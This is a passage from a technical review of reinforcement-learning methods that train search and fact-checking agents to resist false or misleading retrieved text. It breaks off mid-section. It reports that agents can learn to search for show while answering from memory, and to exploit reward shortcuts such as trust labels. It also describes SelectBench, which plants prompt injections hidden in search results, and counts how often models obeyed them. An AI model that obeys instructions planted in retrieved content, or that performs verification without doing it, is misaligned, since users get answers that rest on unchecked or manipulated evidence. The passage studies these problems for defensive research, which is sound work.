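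It is also unclear whose judgment of credibility the agent is learning. Dai and colleagues chose the trusted sites, and the larger model sees the reference answer when it judges the search, so it can recognize a successful search without estimating how reliable the pages looked beforehand. The program that rewards search operators does not check which site the agent picked, so limiting a search to the unsigned health blog would also earn the reward.

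The agent does make some choices of its own about where to search. In one case it limited a question about film release dates to IMDb, a film database, which relied on background knowledge that the site covers such dates. In another, the results described both an astronomer and a psychologist with similar names, and the agent searched Wikipedia to find out which one was relevant to the question. These are sensible search habits, and choosing a source by its reputation is part of judging credibility.

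But the tests are weak evidence of whether the agent can tell reliable sites from unreliable ones. The questions and answers in most of the datasets came from Wikipedia, so an agent that prefers Wikipedia would do well on them even if the site were no more accurate than others. Dai and colleagues present WebFilter as a defense against misinformation, but they did not plant false pages or report how often false pages misled the agent. A more direct test would use questions whose answers appear on unfamiliar sites of differing quality, with no list of trusted sites in the prompt.

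### Do the agents use what they find?

An agent can search diligently and still answer from memory. Several results suggest that outcome rewards encourage this.

Reinforcement learning improves recall even without documents. Jin and colleagues found that it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 18.1% to 27.6%. At 14 billion parameters, the average rose from 22.7% to 35.7%, above the 28.1% that an untrained model achieved with retrieved passages. Sun and colleagues found a similar rise at 7 billion parameters, from 15.2% to 27.2%.

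Part of this gain may come from learning to phrase answers in the form that exact match requires. Supervised training on the same questions also teaches that form, but it lowered the TriviaQA score from 40.8% to 35.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 53.9%. TriviaQA was not in the training data, so the model probably became better at recalling facts it had already learned.

Better recall makes any later test with false passages harder to interpret, because a model that remembers more right answers can reject more false ones by checking them against memory, even if it has learned nothing about sources. Ignoring the documents also lowers such a model's accuracy less. On TriviaQA, Search-R1 scored only 9.9 points higher than the model trained without documents. On PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects, the difference was 25.5 points.

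Agents can also learn to stop searching. In the follow-up study, Jin and colleagues trained one agent with a search engine that returned random passages. The agent soon stopped searching and averaged 24.1%, compared with 43.0% for an agent with a good retriever. With a weaker but still useful keyword search, the agent searched more often and averaged 35.2%. The agents adapted to how useful the search engine was overall, which does not require judging individual passages.

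Training on ordinary search results might also discourage a model from using retrieved text, though to a lesser degree. Search-R1 averaged 43.1% when it received three passages per search during training and 40.0% when it received five. Jin and colleagues suggest that the extra passages were often unhelpful or misleading, which discouraged the model from using retrieved text. They did not test this explanation, and longer inputs could also have made the answer harder to find.

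A different kind of agent, MemAgent, reads a long text in segments and keeps a running summary, which it learned to update through reinforcement learning. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ConvMem*, argue that such agents often answer from pretrained knowledge while appearing to answer from the text. In one case, MemAgent contradicted the text by repeating a misspelling from the dataset's answer label. A correct answer could have come from either the text or memory, but the misspelling was not in the text, which points to memory. This single case shows that an agent can ignore its text, but not how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues were also promoting a rival method that needs no training.

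Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the published 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model and found that it searched on every question and answered 39.4% correctly. When made to answer without searching, it still got 27.6% right, so on more than a quarter of the questions it had searched for an answer it could already give.

Agents develop this habit because the reward doesn't penalize searching, and searching sometimes helps. An agent that always searches therefore scores at least as well as one that tries to search less. Once every response to a question includes a search, training provides no evidence of whether the search was necessary. The advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so the updates that make a step more likely and those that make it less likely roughly cancel when the step appears in every response.

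Lin and colleagues train the decision whether to search separately. Their model first learns to answer both with and without searching. They then sample several answers to each training question to see whether the model can answer from memory, and reward it for predicting this correctly. This reduces unnecessary searches but slightly lowers accuracy. The model learns to assess its own memory, but it still has to decide what to believe when it does search.

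The scores show that Search-R1 does not completely ignore the documents. If it answers 39.4% of questions correctly with searching and 27.6% without, then it needed searching to answer at least 11.8% of all questions correctly, setting aside random variation and the change of prompt. Memory would have been enough for up to 70% of its right answers. On those questions, the agent may have relied on the passages, used them to confirm what it remembered, or ignored them.

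We can't tell these possibilities apart by counting searches. An agent that remembers "86 billion" might search, receive both passages about the brain, and give the remembered figure without considering either. If that figure is right, the reward also reinforces the query, so the agent can learn to search as part of the expected format, much as it learns to write the tags.

An example from the Search-R1 paper shows that an extra search can appear to verify an answer without doing so. The agent was asked where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. It found that the singer was Britney Spears, and then that she was born in McComb, Mississippi. It next searched for McComb's location, which the previous result had already given. Jin and colleagues describe this third search as self-verification, but it returned a page about the town, which could confirm that McComb is in Mississippi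 but not that Spears was born there. To check that, the agent would have needed a second source about her birthplace.

Showing that an agent uses its search results requires changing the results and checking whether its answer changes with them. If the agent answers "86 billion" whether the passages give 86 billion, 97 billion or nothing about the brain, its searches did not influence the answer. If the answer does change with the passages, that shows only that the agent uses them, not that it assesses them, since an agent that believes everything it reads would pass the same test.

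## Reinforcement learning on results with planted falsehoods

Ordinary search results rarely contain false answers, so an agent trained on them loses little reward by trusting the documents. Some researchers have therefore planted falsehoods in the training data. Knowledgeable-R1 mixes true and false passages and encourages the model to fall back on its memory. SelectBench puts true and false text in the same context and penalizes the model for repeating the false parts. CARE keeps rewriting the context to make it more misleading as the model improves.

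### How Knowledgeable-R1 works

Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from a falsehood so convincing that every response in the group repeats it. In *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026) get around this exploration problem by borrowing answers that the model gives without documents. For each training question, the method works as follows:

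1. The model writes 16 answers with only the question in its input. Call these memory answers.
2. It writes another 16 with both the question and the passages in its input. Call these context answers.
3. The program calculates how likely the model would have been to write each memory answer, word for word, if the passages had been in its input too.
4. An exact-match reward scores all the answers, and the update adjusts their probabilities.

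The third step matters most because it lets the update reinforce an answer from memory even when the model is shown passages that would normally have prevented it from giving that answer.

The method uses a local and a global advantage. The local advantage compares an answer with others of the same kind (memory or context), as in GRPO. The global advantage compares it with all the memory and context answers to the question.

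| Answer | Input for which the update changes its probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Memory answer | Question only | Local |
| Context answer | Question and passages | Local plus global |
| Re-scored memory answer | Question and passages | Global, softened if negative |

Suppose the question is how many neurons the brain has, and the only passage is Passage B, the unsigned blog that gives 97 billion. To keep the numbers small, suppose there are eight answers of each kind. All eight context answers say "97 billion", and six of the eight memory answers say "86 billion". GRPO would use only the context answers, which all get the same reward and so provide no learning signal. In the pool of 16, six answers are right, so each right answer has a global advantage of $\sqrt{10/6} \approx +1.29$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{6/10} \approx -0.77$. The update makes "86 billion" more likely when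 Passage B is in the input, even though none of the answers generated with Passage B said it.

Answers based on the retrieved documents get both advantages because those documents are often newer than the model's memory. Lin, Wen and colleagues call the failure to accept a true update "overcorrection".

The last part of the method softens the penalty for wrong memory answers. If $\hat A$ is the global advantage of a re-scored memory answer, the update uses

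$$T(\hat A) = \begin{cases} \hat A & \text{if } \hat A > 0 \\ \beta \hat A & \text{if } \hat A \le 0, \end{cases} \qquad \beta = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{S_{\text{context}} - S_{+}}{S_{-}},\ 0.01,\ 1\right).$$

$S_{\text{context}}$ is the sum of the context answers' advantages in a batch, while $S_+$ and $S_-$ are the sums of the positive and negative advantages of the re-scored memory answers. Within its limits, this value of $\beta$ gives the context answers and the memory answers the same total advantage. The more the context answers outperform the memory answers, the smaller the penalty for a wrong memory answer.

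On one dataset, $\beta$ fell from 0.23 to its minimum of 0.01 within eight training steps and stayed there. At that value, a penalty of −0.77 shrinks to about −0.008, so training reinforces right memory answers but hardly discourages wrong ones. According to an appendix to the paper, the fall is a sign that training had quickly identified the context as unreliable. But under the formula, $\beta$ falls when context answers earn more than memory answers, which implies the opposite. Context answers should earn more here, since half the passages were true and the untrained model could answer only about a quarter of the questions from memory.

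Nearly all of the improvement on that dataset came from the softened penalty. Averaged over true and false passages, the full method answered 56.4% of questions correctly, and a version with $\beta$ fixed at 0.01 answered 56.0%. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, which removes the softening, the score was about 48%, no better than GRPO, so adding memory answers to the pool was not enough by itself.

### Accuracy on false and true passages

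Most of the experiments use ConFiQA, a set of questions paired with either true or counterfactual passages. Its three parts cover single-step questions, multi-step questions, and questions with multiple conflicts. Lin, Wen and colleagues trained on equal numbers of true and false contexts. The table shows exact match scores for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Multi-step, false | Multiple conflicts, false | Single-step, false | Multi-step, true | Multiple conflicts, true | Single-step, true |
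|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no documents | 25.9 | 25.8 | 32.3 | 27.7 | 24.7 | 31.7 |
| No training, with documents | 13.5 | 8.1 | 11.3 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Supervised training | 24.9 | 21.1 | 22.0 | 72.0 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
| GRPO | 26.9 | 19.7 | 26.0 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 80.0 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 43.9 | 37.3 | 29.4 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 80.9 |

On multi-step questions, the untrained model's accuracy fell from 25.9% without documents to 13.5% with false passages. Training with GRPO restored accuracy to about the no-document level, and Knowledgeable-R1 raised it to 43.9%. The improvement was much smaller on single-step questions, where the trained model still did worse with false passages than the untrained model did without documents.

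The supervised baseline's prompt told the model to prioritize its own knowledge if the context conflicted with it. Even so, the model scored no higher on false passages than the untrained model did without documents.

The paper's headline advantage of 22.89 points over GRPO on false passages covers only questions that the untrained model could answer from memory. Across all questions in the three sets, the average advantage is 12.7 points.

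With true passages, Knowledgeable-R1 scored below GRPO in nine of twelve comparisons across four models and the three parts of ConFiQA. Most of the differences were under 5 points, but with Qwen2.5-3B the gap was 10.8 points on questions with multiple conflicts. The abstract's claim that the method causes no degradation when the context is fully accurate is true in comparison with an untrained model, but GRPO is the fairer comparison because it used the same data.

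This trade-off is partly adjustable. When Lin, Wen and colleagues doubled the weight of the context answers for the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 78.0% with true passages and 32.7% with false ones on the multiple-conflict questions. Both scores are higher than GRPO's, although the version with equal weights did better with false passages.

Knowledgeable-R1 also outscored GRPO by 3.5 points on HotpotQA and 3.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, two datasets that mix useful documents with distractors. The researchers supplied only five documents per question so that the evidence would often be incomplete. A model more willing to use its memory has an advantage in that situation too.

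### Better judgment or better use of memory?

The paper also splits the questions by whether the untrained model could answer them from memory. The table gives results for questions with multiple conflicts. The paper labels these columns "multi-step", but the figures match its multiple-conflict results elsewhere.

| Untrained model's memory | Passages | GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
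| Right | True | 93.2 | 95.2 |
| Right | False | 46.5 | 79.6 |
| Wrong | True | 72.2 | 69.1 |
| Wrong | False | 10.4 | 22.6 |

Checking the passage against memory would produce much the same pattern. The largest gain by far is in the second row, where memory has the right answer and the passage contradicts it. In the third row, where the model should believe the passage, Knowledgeable-R1 does slightly worse than GRPO. The overall scores for multi-step questions imply a similar loss, from about 72% to 67%. But on single-step questions the score rose from 72.0% to 73.1%, so training does not always make the model reject true corrections more often.

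The gains in the last row are harder to explain by judgment about passages, because a model that recognizes a false passage still has to find the right answer elsewhere. "Wrong" in the table means that the untrained model failed to recall the answer, so some of these gains probably reflect better recall after training.

A separate test supports this. Lin, Wen and colleagues took multi-step questions that normally came with false passages and tested the models on them without documents. Accuracy rose from 25.9% before training to 31.5% after GRPO and 36.7% after Knowledgeable-R1. Earlier work on Search-R1 found that reinforcement learning improves recall even when no documents are involved, and Knowledgeable-R1 trains recall directly. With false passages, the model trained with Knowledgeable-R1 scores 18 points higher than the untrained model does without documents. It achieves 10.8 of those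 points even when it has no documents.

The remaining 7.2 points show that the trained model did not ignore the context completely, because it did better with false passages than with none. The altered passages may have contained true facts that helped with one step of the question, or names that helped the model remember relevant facts. True passages also raised its accuracy from 35.6% to 75.1%.

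Knowledgeable-R1 gives false passages less influence than GRPO does. Lin, Wen and colleagues compared each model's output probabilities with and without the false passages. Knowledgeable-R1 scored 169 and GRPO 214, where a lower score means that the passages changed the probabilities less. The researchers interpret a low score as reliance on memory.

### Training with very few false passages

A model trained on equal numbers of true and false passages might learn only that documents are often wrong. To test this, Lin, Wen and colleagues reduced the share of false contexts in the training data. The table shows the results for multi-step questions.

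| False contexts in training | GRPO, false passages | Knowledgeable-R1, false passages | Difference | GRPO, true passages | Knowledgeable-R1, true passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3 | 17.3 | +3.0 | 73.6 | 72.1 |
| 25% | 20.0 | 29.3 | +9.3 | 74.9 | 73.8 |
| 50% | 26.9 | 43.9 | +17.0 | 77.6 | 75.1 |

Knowledgeable-R1 still did better than GRPO on false passages when 99% of the training contexts were true. Lin, Wen and colleagues conclude that it learns a "genuine decision boundary" and answers from memory when the context seems unreliable.

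The result only weakly supports that conclusion. The scores imply a test set of 594 questions, so a 3-point difference is about 18 questions, which could easily be chance. At 17.3%, the model was also far less accurate than the untrained model was without documents. Its advantage over GRPO grew steadily with the share of false contexts, which suggests that the training mixture matters a great deal.

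Even a reliable advantage would not require the model to recognize unreliable passages. The method can reinforce correct answers from memory whatever passages are in the input, including true ones. For example, if the university's Passage A is in the context and some responses are still wrong, a remembered "86 billion" gets a positive advantage. Remembered answers could therefore become more resistant to false passages even if the model never saw one in training.

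A memory check is a kind of decision boundary, since the model gives whichever answer it remembers strongly enough, but it is unclear whether the boundary also depends on the evidence. When the number of misleading passages in one test rose from one to eight, Knowledgeable-R1's accuracy fell only from 43.9% to 40.1%. This is impressive robustness, but a model that relies on its memory would be expected to show it too. Eight passages that agree would usually be stronger evidence than one to someone who doesn't know the answer, unless there were signs that they had a common source.

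### When true and false passages conflict

ConFiQA also has a conflict test, which presents true and false passages together. Knowledgeable-R1 had no consistent advantage over GRPO on this test. It scored 76.3% against GRPO's 75.3% with Qwen2.5-7B, 73.7% against 76.6% with Llama 3.1 8B, and 72.5% against 74.0% with Qwen2.5-14B. The paper's text reverses the two Llama scores and presents the conflict results as consistent gains.

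Both methods nevertheless improved considerably on the untrained models, which scored about 60%. To find out how much of this came from memory, we can subtract the questions that untrained Qwen2.5-7B could already answer without documents. On the rest, the published figures imply these accuracies:

| Qwen2.5-7B, memory wrong | True and false passages together |
|---|---|
| No training | 48% |
| GRPO | 68% |
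| Knowledgeable-R1 | 68% |

The model trained with GRPO scored about 72% on similar questions when all the passages were true. When passages conflicted, it lost only a few of those right answers, on questions that the original model could not answer from memory. Choosing between the passages at random would have lost about half of them.

This is the best evidence in the paper for something beyond a simple memory check, and ordinary GRPO achieves it without any of the additions in Knowledgeable-R1. But there are at least three other explanations:

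- **Recognition.** A model that can't recall a name may still find the right one more familiar when it sees both. This would be a memory check with a weaker memory.
- **Traces of editing.** A counterfactual passage can contain details that no longer fit together after someone has changed a name or date. Spotting these would be a real skill, but might not help with carefully written falsehoods.
- **Order.** If the true passage usually came first, a model could learn to prefer that position. The paper does not report results for different orders.

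Before this training, the model already answered roughly 61% of such questions correctly when given only true passages and 48% when given conflicting ones, so it must usually have chosen the true passage. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened this tendency and taught the model to give its answers in the expected form.

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) audits GRPO and two other training methods, also using ConFiQA. It comes to a similar conclusion about grounding, attributing the gains to mechanisms the models had before training. However, grounding is a different goal from resisting falsehoods.

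### SelectBench

Half of Knowledgeable-R1's training contexts contain only false passages, so the model's best option is often to answer from memory. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption* (Chen, Li and colleagues, July 2026) describes a different training set, SelectBench, in which every context contains enough true evidence to answer the question, mixed with text that the model should reject.

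The team first ran a small pilot experiment on the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. When the search results contained outdated or badly formatted text, both models used the good parts and ignored the rest every time. With unsafe content, they often accepted or rejected everything. The smaller model selected only the useful parts in 30% of cases, accepted everything in 15% and rejected everything in 55%. The larger model was selective in only 20% of cases and rejected everything in 70%.

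The researchers then built 1,300 training examples from existing multi-step questions. They kept the supporting evidence and added low-quality text of six types:

- a wrong summary that looks like an answer;
- a fact about a different person or thing with a similar name;
- outdated or misleading information;
- bad advice about which evidence to use;
- text that encourages the model to refuse;
- a prompt injection, meaning an instruction hidden in the search results.

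Each example lists the acceptable answers, the terms a complete answer must include, and "forbidden" phrases from the false text. An example with an injection also has a unique marker that appears in the response if the model obeys it.

The model has to call a search tool, which returns the same prepared text whatever the query. It then receives a reward with three possible values:

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if it did not search, repeated a forbidden phrase or obeyed an injection} \\ +1 & \text{if it searched and its answer is correct, complete and free of both} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

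Responses longer than 768 tokens also lose up to 1 point.

This reward depends on more than the final answer. Exact match needs only a reference answer, but this reward also requires someone to label the falsehoods in the context. If "97 billion" is a forbidden phrase, a response can reach the right answer of 86 billion and still get −1 for repeating the blog's figure along the way.

Chen, Li and colleagues trained two versions of the 4-billion-parameter model, one with rewards from fixed rules that look for the listed phrases and the other with rewards from a language model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups in which every response earns the same reward. The fixed rules then scored all the models on 325 new questions.

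| Outcome | Before training | Trained with rules | Trained with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict success | 73 (22.5%) | 83 (25.5%) | 86 (26.5%) |
| Correct and complete answer | 276 (84.9%) | 276 (84.9%) | 282 (86.8%) |
| Correct answer, but with a forbidden phrase | 203 | 193 | 196 |
| Any forbidden phrase | 236 (72.6%) | 225 (69.2%) | 224 (68.9%) |
| Obeyed an injection (275 questions) | 14 (5.1%) | 18 (6.5%) | 16 (5.8%) |

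Strict success, which requires meeting every condition for the +1 reward, rose by 3 to 4 points. The version trained with rules gave no more correct answers than before, so its whole gain came from using fewer forbidden phrases. In the version trained with the judge, 21 questions changed from failure to success and 8 from success to failure. That difference was significant before correction for the nine planned comparisons ($p = 0.024$) but not after ($p = 0.217$). The smaller gain from the rules was not significant even before correction.

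Neither version became better at resisting injections. The original model obeyed few of them, so training had little to correct, and small changes in the number obeyed are weak evidence of a real difference.

These results do not rule out that the reward could work, because each version had only one training run of 130 updates, with eight or nine questions per update. The test also covers the same general types of bad text as the training data, so even a larger gain would not have shown that the model could reject other kinds of falsehood.

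### Repeating a falsehood and believing it

Before training, 203 of the model's 276 correct answers came with a forbidden phrase. This count may overstate how often the model adopted false text, because the scorer looks for these phrases in the model's reasoning as well as in its final answer. In many of the 203 cases, the model may have mentioned a claim without believing it.

The rules make an exception for some rejections. A forbidden phrase doesn't count if a negation appears among the four words before it, or if "wrong", "false", "unsafe" or "unsupported" comes soon after. Consider three ways to reason about the two brain passages:

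> The figure is not 97 billion. The university gives 86 billion.

> 97 billion is wrong. The university gives 86 billion.

> The blog's 97 billion conflicts with the university's figure, so I will use 86 billion.

The first two pass. The third has no negation before the phrase and none of the four words after it, so it counts as adoption and scores −1, even though it contains the best explanation. A response that gave no useful answer and never mentioned the blog would score 0. Under the fixed rules, a model that compares sources in writing therefore risks a lower reward than one that doesn't.

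Training may then teach the model to avoid mentioning false claims, which could look like better judgment in the results. Chen, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their scorer is conservative when the reasoning mentions a forbidden phrase. Results for the final answers alone would help show how many of the 203 cases were real mistakes.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) ran into a similar problem when it tested models on passages with altered facts to distinguish answers based on the passage from answers based on memory. Some responses reported the passage's value, gave the value the model remembered and objected that the source seemed wrong. The paper's original rule left these cases undecided because both values appeared. A revised count found no such responses from models with fewer than 7 billion parameters and one at 7 billion, but they made up a quarter of the records for Qwen2.5-14B.

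Objections of this kind help readers by alerting them to a disagreement they can investigate. They are still memory checks, since they count only if the model knows the right value. SelectBench's scorer would accept or reject them depending on their exact wording.

Some evidence suggests that the SelectBench model relies on more than memory. Without documents, it got only 18.0% of other HotpotQA questions right, both before and after training with the judge. On the SelectBench test, whose questions also come from HotpotQA, it got about 85% right. The scoring was more lenient on SelectBench, but this can hardly explain such a large difference. Most of the right answers must have come from the true evidence in the context, despite the false text around it.

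But the model could do this before training. It could also have used the difference between real Wikipedia sentences and artificial insertions, some of which give advice or instructions instead of facts. Unlike with Knowledgeable-R1, training did not improve recall, so the small gain in strict success probably reflects a change in how the model treats the planted text or writes about it.

### Training against an adversary

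A model trained on a fixed set of falsehoods can learn to recognize those particular falsehoods. Earlier supervised methods tried to prevent this by training on several kinds of falsehood. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, describes two such methods. RAAT (2024) sorts realistic retrieval errors into types and trains the model on each. RbFT (2025) trains the model to detect defective documents and extract whatever is useful from them.

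Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Context-attended Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multi-step Retrieval Augmented Generation*, instead let the falsehoods change during training. Their method, CARE, alternates between two steps:

1. A reward model estimates how accurate the system's responses are. The program then rewrites the context to lower this estimate, using "text gradients", which are written suggestions for revising a text.
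2. Reinforcement learning trains the system to answer accurately in spite of the rewritten context.

In outline, this is a contest over the same quantity:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{c}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(\theta, c)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $c$ for the context and $R$ for the estimated accuracy. Training moves from easy examples to hard ones. This should help with the exploration problem.

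Ren and colleagues report that CARE outperforms other methods on multi-step datasets under several kinds of noise, but they don't give the margin in their abstract.

An adversary is a promising way to remove superficial shortcuts. If the model has learned to reject Passage B because the blog is unsigned, the adversary could add an author. If the model then started to look for citations, the adversary could invent some. Any habit based on a single feature of the false text would stop earning rewards once the adversary learned to imitate or remove that feature.

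Checking the context against memory is much harder to defeat this way, because the adversary can change the context but not what the model remembers. For familiar facts, the check works however convincing the passage is. Adversarial training could therefore push a model more strongly towards relying on its memory than training on a fixed set of falsehoods does.

If the adversary can rewrite every passage and forge every sign of reliability, the model has no evidence to judge and can answer only from memory. If the adversary must leave some true passages unchanged, the model can still earn rewards on unfamiliar questions by working out which passages to trust.

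The reward model may also be a weakness, because a context can lower the estimated accuracy either by misleading the system or by causing the reward model to underrate a correct answer. In the second case, reinforcement learning would penalize good responses. Checking answers against references, where they exist, would reduce this risk.

### What the three rewards pay for

The methods differ more in how they treat the reasoning and the context than in which answers they reward. Suppose the model has searched and found both passages about the brain, and that "97 billion" is a forbidden phrase in SelectBench. The table shows the rewards for six possible responses, using SelectBench's fixed rules and assuming that CARE's reward model estimates accuracy correctly.

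| Response | Knowledgeable-R1 | SelectBench | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "86 billion", after noting that the blog's 97 billion conflicts with the university's figure | 1 | −1 | High |
| "86 billion", based on the university's page alone | 1 | +1 | High |
| "86 billion", from memory | 1 | +1 | High |
| "I can't tell which figure is right" | 0 | 0 | Low |
| "90 billion" | 0 | 0 | Low |
| "97 billion" | 0 | −1 | Low |

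All three methods give the second and third responses the same reward, so none directly favors using good evidence over remembering the answer. SelectBench requires a search, but a model can search and then ignore the results.

Only SelectBench scores admitting uncertainty differently from repeating the falsehood. For a model deciding whether to give the blog's figure or decline to answer, the values of +1, 0 and −1 work like an abstention-aware reward with a penalty of 1. The protection is incomplete because a wrong answer that isn't on the forbidden list, such as "90 billion", scores 0, the same as admitting uncertainty.

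SelectBench's reward also works only where false claims are already labeled. The researchers planted the false text, so they knew what to forbid. To use the reward on real search results, someone would first have to find the false claims in them, which is the task the model is supposed to learn. Knowledgeable-R1 needs only questions with known answers, so it could in principle train on ordinary search results.

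The contexts determine which abilities can earn these rewards. In the four-policy example, credibility judgment beat the memory check only when the training set included conflicting passages about facts the model didn't know. Knowledgeable-R1's false contexts contain few competing claims to compare, so training on them mostly rewards recall. SelectBench supplies true evidence alongside the falsehoods for every question, including many the model can't answer from memory, so the model has more opportunity to earn rewards by judging evidence. However, SelectBench's scorer can penalize the model for writing that judgment down.

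## Tests that change one cue and hold the evidence fixed

An accuracy score doesn't show what produced the right answers. Suppose a fact-checking model judges 100 claims and gets 65 right. Researchers then change the labels for each source's reliability, and 12 verdicts change, six from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. The score is still 65, even though those 12 verdicts depended on the labels.

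Researchers find such cases with a one-cue test, in which they alter one feature of the input, keep every other word fixed and count how often the model's answer changes. If the model always picks its most likely next token, its output doesn't vary by chance, so only the altered feature can explain a change. The test doesn't require a reference answer, but researchers must decide whether the answer ought to change, and that decision is open to dispute.

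### TRUSTSWAP

Some retrieval systems attach a reliability label to each source. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, published a test of how models use these labels. In their test, TRUSTSWAP, the model receives a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with a text, a web domain and a label of high, medium, low or unknown trust. It returns three outputs:

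- a verdict, which is "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information";
- a confidence between 0 and 1;
- a yes or no on whether it needs to search further, which the test records without running the search.

TRUSTSWAP then swaps the high and low labels and changes nothing else. Su and colleagues propose a "contract" under which the verdict should depend on the texts, and the labels should affect only the confidence and the search request.

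The test covers 1,584 claims from three datasets. AVeriTeC supplies 984 real-world claims with evidence from the web, CONFACT supplies 400 claims whose sources often conflict, and SciFact supplies 200 claims about scientific abstracts. Two prompts for each dataset make six settings. Su and colleagues count a changed verdict only if the model's confidence was at least 0.7 before or after the swap.

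Confidence and search requests each moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, but the verdicts also changed. The table shows results for the main setting, AVeriTeC with a neutral prompt. A reversal is a switch between "supports" and "refutes", and the other changes are switches to or from "not enough information". The last two columns cover evidence whose labels changed from high to low.

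| Model | Verdicts changed (%) | Reversals (%) | Confidence (points) | Search requests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 7.6 | 1.2 | −6.6 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3 4B after GRPO | 8.9 | 1.9 | −7.3 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.5 | 4.2 | −11.0 | +11.7 |
| Qwen3 8B after GRPO | 15.0 | 2.6 | −12.4 | +17.3 |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3 | 2.6 | −14.3 | +17.6 |

Across all six settings, the swap changed 4–23% of confident verdicts for the Qwen3 models and 16–50% for Veri-R1. With the neutral prompt, the ranges are 4–15% and 16–35%. The upper ends of the overall ranges come from the second prompt, which tells the model not to let labels decide the verdict, but also advises it to request more searching "rather than committing to a definitive verdict" when only low-trust sources bear on the claim. For the trained 4B model, this prompt raised the share of changed verdicts from 8.9% to 20.0%, but 18.6 of those 20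 points were abstentions, and reversals fell slightly. Because the prompt combined the rule with advice to break it, it was a poor test of Su and colleagues' conclusion that stating the rule doesn't help.

Ordinary accuracy scores would have shown little of this. The trained 4B model correctly judged 69.7% of false claims with the original labels and 69.6% with the swapped ones. Its accuracy fell by 4 points on true claims and rose by 2 on claims without enough evidence.

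Stable verdicts aren't enough either, since a model that always answered "refutes" would get a perfect score. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) instead removes evidence, which should change the verdict to "not enough information". The models' verdicts mostly did change that way, and at most 2.98% switched directly between support and refutation.

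A cue can also affect one kind of output from a model but not another. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), changing the stated author of a text shifted models' reliability ratings by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale, but the models corrected every wrong answer they were shown, whichever author was named.

### The highest rate: Veri-R1

Veri-R1 is a fact-checking agent that He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained with GRPO on a system built from Search-R1. They anticipated one kind of shortcut, in which the model checks part of a claim and guesses the rest. Their reward is

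$$R = w\,R_{\text{label}} + R_{\text{evidence}} + R_{\text{format}},$$

where $R_{\text{label}}$ is 2 for the right verdict. For claims that the evidence supports or refutes, the weight $w$ is 1 if the model cites all the required evidence, 0.5 if it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise. For claims without enough evidence, $w$ is always 1.

This reward discourages lucky guesses, but it may also encourage abstention. Suppose the model assigns a 60% probability to a claim being supported by the evidence and 40% to it lacking enough evidence, and it has found three of the four required pieces. Ignoring the reward's other terms, answering "supports" earns 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 on average, while "not enough information" earns 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. A model trained this way might easily give up a verdict when a label casts doubt on its evidence. Most of Veri-R1's changed verdicts were abstentions.

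The training may not have caused them. Su and colleagues did not test the model Veri-R1 started from, and they used their own prompt instead of the one Veri-R1 was trained with. Veri-R1's training evidence came from a trusted collection, so training did not expose it to labels of differing reliability.

### What reinforcement learning changed

The Qwen3 models can be compared before and after training. Su and colleagues trained each size for 25 steps on 311 claims, rewarding correct verdicts, correct formatting and citation of the right evidence. The reward did not use trust labels. After training, the share of changed verdicts hardly changed for the 4B model, but for the 8B model it rose in all 30 combinations of the six settings and the random seeds.

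| Setting (Qwen3 8B) | Verdicts changed, before → after training | Reversals, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC, neutral prompt | 10.5 → 15.0 | 4.2 → 2.6 |
| AVeriTeC, prompt with the rule | 15.8 → 22.6 | 2.3 → 2.3 |
| SciFact, neutral prompt | 6.2 → 12.7 | 3.1 → 1.9 |
| SciFact, prompt with the rule | 7.2 → 10.4 | 1.4 → 0.5 |
| CONFACT, neutral prompt | 4.9 → 6.7 | 3.1 → 2.5 |
| CONFACT, prompt with the rule | 10.2 → 14.1 | 2.5 → 1.7 |

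In the main setting, the share of confident verdicts that changed to abstentions rose from 6.3% to 12.5%. Reversals became rarer in that setting and did not increase in any other. Someone who thinks a model may reasonably abstain when its sources look unreliable would conclude that the training did no harm and may have helped.

The model could learn a shortcut from the training claims. The correct verdict was "refutes" for every claim with a low-trust source, and claims with either of the other two verdicts had only high-trust sources. A model that answered "refutes" whenever it saw a low-trust label would have been right on all of those claims. GRPO reinforces whatever accompanies correct answers, so a reward can teach a model to use the labels even if the reward doesn't refer to them.

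Yet the 8B model's behavior doesn't fit that lesson well. If it had learned that a low label means "refutes", lowering the labels should have turned more "supports" verdicts into "refutes", but these reversals fell. A simpler explanation is that training made the model abstain more in general. With the original labels, its share of "not enough information" verdicts rose from 16% to 26%. More of its verdicts may then have been close to the border between answering and abstaining, where any small edit can change them. Su and colleagues do not report a comparison with a meaningless edit, such as writing the labels in lower case, which would help to separate this explanation from greater reliance on labels.

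### Training on both versions

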